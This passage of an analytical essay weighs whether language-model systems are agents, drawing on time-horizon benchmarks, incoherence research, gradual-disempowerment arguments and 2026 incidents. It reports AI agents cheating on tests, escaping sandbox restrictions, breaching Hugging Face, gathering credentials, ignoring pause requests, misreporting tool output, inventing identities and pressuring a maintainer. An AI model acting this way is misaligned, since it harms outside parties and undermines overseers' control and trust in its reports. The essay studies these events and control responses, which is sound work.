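| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority's are not, because majorities accept each of the two grounds for dismissal but reject the dismissal itself. The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the grounds and accepting the conclusion that follows. It will then dismiss the employee, although two of its three members think it should not. Anyone who wants to predict what the committee will do next has to look at its past decisions, not poll its members.

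Companies and ministries have procedures for keeping their judgements consistent, and they act on the results. The market system has no such procedure for its prices and does not act on them. The family in which Farrell and Shalizi place language models therefore probably includes both agents and non-agents, so a model's membership does not show which it resembles.

Farrell and colleagues mention that companies can have a kind of legal personhood, but they present this as part of a habit of treating large systems as if they were agents. They trace the habit to storytelling and call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". A more practical reason to treat a company as a person is that a supplier needs someone to sue when the company does not pay.

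The proposal in *Science* to build society-like groups of models that debate one another raises the same issue. If such a group could reach joint conclusions and carry them out, it might meet List and Pettit's conditions even if no model in it did. In a later paper on AI, List treated both organisations and some AI systems as non-human, goal-directed agents. This parallel should calm some of the people who fear AI agents, because a water company can be an agent without an inner life or a secret wish to be free, and so could a piece of software.

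### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measurements of what looped models can do come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a model is likely to succeed half of the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

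According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has people complete the tasks to find out how long they take, and runs each model about eight times on each one. It then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's probability of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives a horizon for 80 per cent reliability:

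h₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

If β were 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours. An office that cannot check every result should care more about the 80 per cent horizon.

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the earlier margins of error. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that month that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) took this as a sign that her forecast had been much too conservative.

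She did not take the figure literally, though. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has had to guess how long a person would take. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Opus 4.5 it ran from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies the values from METR's data file. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

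Long horizons are evidence of agency in the sense that a thermostat has it. Small uncorrected mistakes add up quickly over many steps, so a model that completes day-long tasks half the time must either make very few mistakes or correct most of them. But long horizons don't show whether a model would pursue anything without being given a task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) distinguishes what AI systems can do from what they are likely to do in practice, which it calls propensity, and describes work on propensity as something METR was still exploring.

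One METR evaluation incidentally gave evidence about propensity. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating among the public models that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

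The model found a disallowed way to get a high score, which looks more like pursuing a goal than anything in the horizon figures does. Shalizi's account explains this only in part. METR believes that the wording of prompts can affect how often models cheat, as one would expect if a prompt conditions a distribution. But the model adapted its exploits to the test environment, so a general tendency to write text about cheating would not have been enough.

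In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks and said that its summary was not meant to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons greatly overstate what models do in real work. In data that OpenAI and Google released about use inside their own companies, models succeed on much shorter tasks. At 80 per cent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest. Naam thinks the main reason is that a benchmark can include only tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and most real tasks are messier.

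This is a serious objection to forecasts that rely on the chart, and it supports Farrell and Shalizi's view that organisations are harder to automate than enthusiasts think. The objection matters less to whether models are agents, because a system that can stay on course for one hour of messy work, rather than twelve hours of tidy work, is still correcting its own errors.

### "Hot messes"

Farrell and Shalizi came closest to answering the case for agentic systems in their 2026 essay. They wrote that the language models in today's systems "are not, in fact, optimizers", although an optimizer adjusts their parameters during training. They added that models tend to become "hot messes" the longer they reason, and that scaling cannot readily fix this. They cite experiments by Hägele and colleagues that test whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being erratic.

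Hägele and colleagues ran models many times on the same problem, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". In SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks they use, a model tries to repair real software and a set of tests checks the repair. Suppose there are four tests, and every attempt passes the same two. The error is 0.5 and all of it is bias, so the incoherence is 0. If each attempt instead passes a random two, the error is still 0.5, but half of it is variance, so the incoherence is 0.5.

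They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family on coding and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. In all of these areas, results tended to be more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder problems take longer, but the pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same problem, even though both were about equally accurate. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest.

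The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

A high incoherence score may mean only that a good model's remaining failures are occasional slips. If a model passes a single test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is *p*. A model that passes nine times in ten therefore scores 0.9, while one that always fails scores 0. The comparison of long and short attempts is more informative, because the two groups did about equally well.

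Farrell and Shalizi draw a stronger conclusion from Hägele and colleagues' paper than it supports. The paper's remark that language models are not optimizers applies to models before reinforcement learning, a qualification Farrell and Shalizi omit. More importantly, agents don't have to be optimizers. Farrell and Shalizi take from Simon the idea that people usually "satisfice", or settle for something good enough, because they cannot work out what would be best. If agents had to optimize, people would not count as agents. Hägele and colleagues write that AI systems are like humans in this respect. Incoherent failures are also compatible with having a goal. A tired driver who misses a turning on one trip and goes through a red light on another is still trying to get home.

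On Dennett's test, the results count somewhat against treating a model as the single-minded pursuer of one goal, since that description poorly predicts what an erratic system will do. As the researchers say, the results also make one kind of catastrophe seem less likely and accidents more likely. But the researchers tested models from 2025, and only on tasks with a known right answer, because bias has no meaning without a target. They also believe their tasks rewarded roughly the right things. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. Sol's cheating may be an example, because Sol repeatedly sought a high score by means the task ruled out.

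The average of several attempts is less erratic than a single attempt. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. This works for exam questions, but not for actions such as sending an email, which an agent can't repeat and average.

### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, of the University of Warwick, draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology and think that all of this looks for agency in the wrong place. They see agency as a status that people give one another in their dealings. It depends on accountability, meaning that others can blame or praise an agent and expect it to explain itself. On this view, no test of a model on its own could show whether it is an agent, and it makes no sense to say that models are becoming "more agentic".

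They checked six definitions from 1990s AI research against a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which has two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose, and foreseeing how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act. All six definitions include control and design for a purpose. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any accountability, because under it an agent is expected to return favours.

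Timaite and Castelle then ask what would have to be true for people to hold a model accountable. Blaming it for a failure seems pointless if it cannot learn from the blame. It will readily produce explanations for its behaviour, but these may have little to do with the causes. Finally, they ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return.

They also criticise researchers who look for deception in language models. An experimenter who tells a model that it wants to achieve something by deceptive means, and then finds deception, has assumed from the start that the model is an agent. This is a good objection to such experiments, and it is close to Shalizi's point about prompting. It is weaker against METR's observations of Sol, because METR was trying to measure how well Sol did software tasks and the cheating interfered with the measurement.

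The main difficulty with their theory is that a model's effects don't depend on anybody's opinion of it. If a model running in a loop is about to delete a database, it will do so whether the staff regard it as a colleague or a tool. The theory also fits babies and wild animals badly, because they plainly act even though nobody expects them to account for themselves. It is much more useful for deciding who should take the blame than for predicting what a system will do.

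Timaite and Castelle point out that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because an agent can take the blame for its own mistakes. They cite critics of this "agency washing", and predict that talk of AI agency will make sense only once people or the law consistently hold such systems accountable. Licensing is one way to start doing so. For example, California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate in limited areas, as part of a scheme that included insurance.

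Farrell and Shalizi could accept most of this view because it treats agency as a relation among people, which is how they describe social technologies. On this view, a company counts as an agent because it can pay damages and send someone to answer questions. Salvaggio imagines an automated system that wrongly denies a retiree benefits. Someone at the agency that installed the model owes her an explanation, even though the model can generate one.

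## What the argument implies for the risks of agentic AI

Farrell compares language models with markets to calm fears of a machine uprising, but *Shoggoths amongst us* also contains material for a much gloomier conclusion, that software can harm people without having goals. People who find the comparison reassuring can easily forget that a retiree who wrongly loses her benefits is no better off if the software that refused her had no goals.

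### Comfort and alarm from one analogy

The premise of the reassuring argument is that language models belong to the same family as markets and bureaucracies. Those systems have no intentions, so they cannot resent anyone or plot a revolt. People have lived with them for two centuries, often miserably, and have learned to limit the damage. Farrell concludes that machine learning will not "rise up in anger", any more (or any less) than the older systems have. He expects it to transform those systems, modestly or substantially, and thinks it is less likely to replace them.

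The alarming argument starts from the same premises, that language models belong to the same family as markets and bureaucracies and that none of them have intentions. But markets and bureaucracies have ruined and killed people on a vast scale anyway. Farrell himself says that markets cannot care whether they "crush the powerless, or devour the virtuous", and famine could happen in Maoist China without any official wanting it. If language models are the same kind of thing, showing that they want nothing does not show that they are safe.

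Both conclusions can be true, because one is about motives and the other is about damage. They conflict only over what we can infer from two centuries of experience with markets and bureaucracies. That experience is good evidence about language models only if whatever kept those older systems within bounds will also restrain the models.

### People as brakes

The older systems were restrained partly because they ran on people. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, an accountant can send the real figures to a newspaper, and dockers can stop unloading ships. People often comply instead, as officials did in the famine when they went along with the inflated harvest figures, but a ruler can never be sure that they will.

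Suppose that carrying out a secret and illegal order takes 200 officials, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If 200 copies of one model do the work instead, their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If every copy reacted to the order in the same way, the chance of a leak would fall back to 1 per cent. Real copies differ somewhat, because each draws its own sample and sees different text, so the true figure would lie between 1 per cent and the figure for independent decisions. The similarity between copies can also lead to more refusals, since a developer who trains the model to refuse such orders makes all 200 copies refuse.

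Institutions are also slow to expand. A ministry that wants twice as many inspectors has to recruit and train them, which gives opponents time to organise, whereas a company can double its software agents just by paying for more computing.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this difference into a theory of how humanity could lose control without an AI revolt. They call a system "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want. They think that economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned at present, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, boycotting and striking, but more because institutions need people in order to work. This dependence is hard to notice because institutions have always needed people.

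Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it because they want to earn money, and the customer can pay because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and producers would have less reason to make what workers want.

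Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that the need for taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers pushed governments to become more responsive. They point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive. It could also replace much of its police and army with machines, and so lose the people who might have refused its orders.

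Culture has depended on people too, because an idea that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of change in Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot personality that alarmed Kevin Roose in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the stories ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out Sydney-like behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The pattern has done little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

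Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can just move the problem. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs, it protects their incomes, but a state that used to depend on their taxes now has economic power over them.

In the milder outcome, people grow richer while losing influence over what the economy is for. In the worse one, they cannot compete with machines for land and energy and struggle to meet their basic needs. Either could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, because the institutions around those systems could still drift away from what people want.

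This seems to contradict Shalizi, who says that markets and bureaucracies run on people yet treat them like straw dogs. But both claims can be true, because a labour market can be indifferent to each worker while depending on workers in general. A weaver can lose her job to a machine, even though a general strike would show that the market still depends on workers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the indifference now felt by unlucky individuals could extend to nearly everyone.

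The forecast depends on AI replacing most human labour, including most of the administrative work that Farrell and Shalizi think no descendant of current models can take over. The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope, because Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The source of a state's income therefore matters less if citizens already have strong institutions, which is a reason to strengthen those institutions before that source changes.

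The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that every feedback loop in *Gradual Disempowerment* makes matters worse and none slows the decline, so the paper has society slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology, in which inventors open a door and other people choose whether to walk through it.

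Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of powerful AI may disrupt society before the AI exists, a disruption he calls a "social singularity". He models it on a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. DOGE's attitude to expert staff, which rested partly on a forecast of AGI, fits the idea well.

Jedlička's criticism fairly describes the paper's feedback loops, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The disagreement is about timing, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers. Opposition can therefore prevent disempowerment if it comes early enough, and Jedlička's examples of resistance all come from periods when people were still needed.

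### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, software agents did disobey, though at a much smaller scale than in any of these forecasts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

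They got around both restrictions and exchanged messages on an improvised board. From there they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and limited private data, and into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An internal model that OpenAI had not planned to release did most of this.

OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

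Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. But some had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise the scores of the many agents who continued it days after finding an answer that would have passed.

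The agents were also slow to give up on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

The agents' goals changed as they communicated, and nobody at OpenAI had given them the new ones. Some agents left their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Another paused after recognising that the action it was considering would be unauthorised, but a third told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

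Timaite and Castelle point out that a model's written reasoning may not describe the real causes of what it does, but in this case the reasoning matches the actions. It also matches the account of a Hugging Face employee on the other side of the breach, who told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

In the test, the agents were instructed to hack and lacked protections that customers' versions have, so the incident can't show how often an ordinary office assistant would behave like this. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also limited them to studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the breach extended, or whether OpenAI's repairs would work.

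### The British tests

A second incident followed within two weeks, while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing several companies' models on simulated cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, in some cases against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual filters against misuse.

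The most serious case involved an open-source project. According to SecurityBrief UK, the agent submitted a malicious change, invented online identities to influence the approval process, and pressured the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute reports in its technical paper, quoted by Willison, that all the agents' attempts failed and that it knows of no harm done. It adds that nobody can be sure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

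The instructions were partly to blame. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and the prompt named the simulated networks they could attack. But OpenAI notes that nobody had told them explicitly what they could and could not do on the open internet, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause. The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "genie behavior" for such conduct, a name that recalls wishes granted to the letter. (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, applies it to the British tests.)

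A clearer prompt might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but the prompt's lack of clarity doesn't explain the invented identities. Most people hired to test a company's security would know without being told that they shouldn't deceive an uninvolved stranger.

### Whether the incidents embarrass the view

Farrell's sentence about uprisings is still true if taken literally. The July agents were trying to get a passing mark, not acting out of anger, and the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But readers of the *Economist* essay would be wrong to conclude that they need not worry about software escaping confinement.

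The alarming half of the analogy fits the incidents much better. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company because a scoring system appeared to reward the attack, which required no ill will toward the company. A firm behaves in much the same way when it pollutes a river because clean disposal costs more.

The view is also right to draw attention to the organisation around the machines. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents' activity had brought down one of its servers, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. They fixed the server, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing, and failing to act on, several warnings.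 Simon and Lindblom would have recognised the problem, because one part of a large organisation had information that another part needed.

Other claims in the theory look worse after July. The *Science* article describes models that just sample and generate, which is a poor guide to systems that spent days trying to break into other people's computers. Farrell and Shalizi's claim that models become "hot messes" as they reason for longer is partly right. Agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and the whole attack was based on a mistake about the scorer. But this disorder did not prevent the breach and may have helped it.

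To see why, suppose that a particular step in an attack is so unlikely that only one agent in 500 would find it. A single agent would almost certainly fail. With 1,200 agents working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (499/500)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

Farrell and Shalizi consider models one at a time in their argument about incoherence. Variation between attempts makes a single agent unreliable, but a group of agents that share their results can use that variation to search for a solution. If one agent succeeds and can post its discovery, all the others have it too.

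The message board also fits poorly with the definition of a social technology as a means of reorganising relations among people. Agents on the board divided up work, offered expertise in exchange for help, and waited when one agent asked for time to prepare its next step. Some ended their own runs to give the rest information about the scorer. This was mutual adjustment as Lindblom described it, but among programs. Simon's broader idea of complex information processing covers it easily. Farrell and colleagues proposed groups of models that debate one another, hoping for diversity of perspective, but they said less about what such a group might do to outsiders.

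The view is consistent with the incidents, and its gloomier version makes sense of them, but it didn't predict them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, published two months earlier, urged people to study "actually-existing AI" instead of imagined superintelligence, and by July the AI that existed included a swarm that had broken out of a test.

The incidents illustrate both of the differences that *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on, but they don't confirm its argument, which doesn't require any AI system to misbehave. The agents were quick, going from the first message on the rebuilt board to a breach of Hugging Face in about three days, while OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, more than a week after the breach began. In the British case, an attack stopped when it reached a person who could refuse.

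### Between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

In 2025, much of the public argument about AI's future centered on two opposing documents. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a scenario in which companies use AI to speed up AI research. Each generation of AI helps build the next until the systems exceed human intelligence and slip out of control, partly because of rivalry between the United States and China. In the worse ending, machines spread through the solar system and keep bioengineered creatures who are "to humans what corgis are to wolves".

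The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in effect replied with "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and computers, whose benefits took decades to arrive because organisations had to change first. Air traffic control still uses some mid-20th-century technology. They doubt that AI could improve itself into a superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside its technical design. They also doubt that a machine could become vastly better than trained people at forecasting, because enormous amounts of calculation do not help with it as they do with chess.

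Alexander wrote a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, and the *AI 2027* side calls AI a "profoundly abnormal" technology. The two sides disagree about how fast AI will advance and, partly as a result, about whether a system with its own agenda will emerge. If outside bottlenecks continue to slow AI, people will have time to notice and correct a dangerous system, but Alexander's side expects AI research to accelerate too quickly for people to react.

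Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, says that his position is not a compromise between *AI 2027* and the view of Narayanan and Kapoor. He sees AI as one more stage of industrialisation, so he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption will be slow, and adds that this is also because every major technology sets off political struggles over who will benefit. But he thinks that calling AI "normal" hides how strange and disruptive the earlier stages were. He also complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, offer few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. He admits that his view is easier to reach from theirs than from *AI 2027*.

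The July breach supports parts of each account. As in *AI 2027*, agents evaded their controls and cooperated without permission, but nothing in the breach suggests the long-term plan that the scenario describes. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the agents wasted days on a misunderstanding, and that OpenAI afterwards delayed its largest training runs and tightened its controls. OpenAI's response is also the sort of corrective feedback that Jedlička thinks the gloomy scenarios leave out.

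However, bottlenecks protect people from some risks more than others. A hospital that wants to use an AI system has to buy it, test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators, which takes years. An agent that breaks into the hospital's network needs none of this. Slow adoption therefore limits AI's benefits and the job losses it causes much more than it limits intrusions. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that societies should build systems able to withstand a variety of shocks addresses this problem better than their argument that adoption will be slow.

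### Each side's charge of distraction

Farrell and colleagues say that the story of large models as superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from the real problems and opportunities. These include who gains and loses income, whether culture becomes more uniform, and which officials and experts gain power over the people whose data the models use. According to the 2026 essay, more grounded research keeps getting dragged back into "irresolvable fights" about when the Singularity will arrive.

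The opposite charge is that the social-technology view distracts from catastrophe. If there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone within a few decades, then studying how chatbots affect job applications wastes scarce attention. Farrell writes that social shocks must look like "irrelevant froth" to his opponents. The July incident has strengthened the charge. In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

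Both charges assume that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other, and neither side has measured whether it does. The assumption is probably true of newspaper columns and research budgets, but less true of the work itself. OpenAI and the British institute were running tests because people worried that models might become dangerous agents. A team that thought of models only as something like library catalogues would have had no reason to run them. But the testers then missed the warnings for ordinary organisational reasons, which Farrell and Shalizi would have them study.

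The *Science* article treated how to handle future agent-like systems as a separate debate from the effects of large models "at present and in the immediate future". That division made sense in March 2025, but it is hard to maintain now that systems built on language models are attacking strangers' computers. Any account of present harm has to include these systems.

### Deposit insurance, securities law and editors

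Farrell and colleagues draw some hope from the institutions that grew up to restrain earlier technologies. These included editors, peer review and libel law for print, and election law, deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for markets, democracies and bureaucracies. They worked to varying degrees and needed constant revision, and people inside and outside each system had to fight for them over long periods.

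Deposit insurance helps prevent bank runs. Suppose a bank has 100 customers with $1,000 each. It keeps $20,000 in cash and has lent the other $80,000, but selling the loans in a hurry would raise only $50,000. If everyone tries to withdraw at once, the bank can pay 70 customers and the last 30 get nothing. Each customer therefore has a reason to rush to withdraw on hearing a rumour, even if all the loans are good. Once the government guarantees every deposit, customers no longer have that reason to rush, and a sound bank is much less likely to need the guarantee.

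Deposit insurance works by changing what frightened people expect, so it cannot restrain a software agent directly. The same approach may work better on AI's social effects. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people for work that they expect machines to take over. This makes the machines more necessary, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Some kind of guarantee for people who train in threatened professions would act on those expectations, as would a rule that an agency must keep enough experts to work without its software. Farrell and colleagues propose neither measure and mention deposit insurance only as a precedent.

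Insurance can also pay victims without anyone having to prove what a machine intended. If the operators of agents had to insure against the damage, insurers would want to inspect their controls before setting a price. But insurance can also encourage carelessness, which is why governments that guarantee deposits supervise banks too. Insurers would also have few past incidents on which to base premiums.

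Securities regulation fits more closely. It makes companies publish information that investors cannot get for themselves, and it gives a public body the power to investigate. After the July breach, OpenAI published a technical report and gave outsiders around 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt says the investigators took no payment and calls the arrangement an excellent precedent. But OpenAI decided whether to allow an investigation, and its agreement with the investigators set the limits. A regulator with powers like the SEC's could have demanded evidence about the safeguards and asked why the warnings in May went unheeded.

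Inspecting agents would be harder because their records may be unreliable. The investigators found that agents had deliberately misrepresented a tool's output in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The examples they saw were easily spotted tests, and they saw no agent succeed in altering the original record during the week they studied. Accountants also deal with falsified books, and one of their answers is to keep records that the person under audit cannot alter, which would make sense for agents too.

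The remedies developed for print may be the most useful. In libel cases, courts hold the people who published the words responsible. The same approach would hold companies responsible for their agents without first settling whether the agents have goals. The person who rejected the malicious code in the British test was doing an editor's job. Peer review of software is an old social technology, and it worked on a new kind of contributor. It would work less well if agents sent maintainers hundreds of plausible changes a day, or if maintainers had a copy of the model that wrote the changes review them.

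These precedents help least with the problem of speed. Stock exchanges offer a better precedent because they halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, which gives people time to think. Operators could stop all their agents when activity passes some limit, and investigate before restarting them. The server failure of 4 July could have triggered such a stop. Instead, OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its tests, and on 8 July the agents had a new message board.

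These protections usually came after the disasters. The United States created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and the SEC a year later, after the crash of 1929. Learning from disaster is acceptable when a society can recover from it, as the United States did from the Depression. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of influence that nobody could reverse, and say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They suggest starting with measurement, such as tracking AI's share of economic output separately from those of labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by machines.

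The reformers of the 1930s had votes, and the workers among them could strike. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that this power comes from employers' and governments' dependence on people, then people need to build equivalent protections against AI while that dependence lasts.
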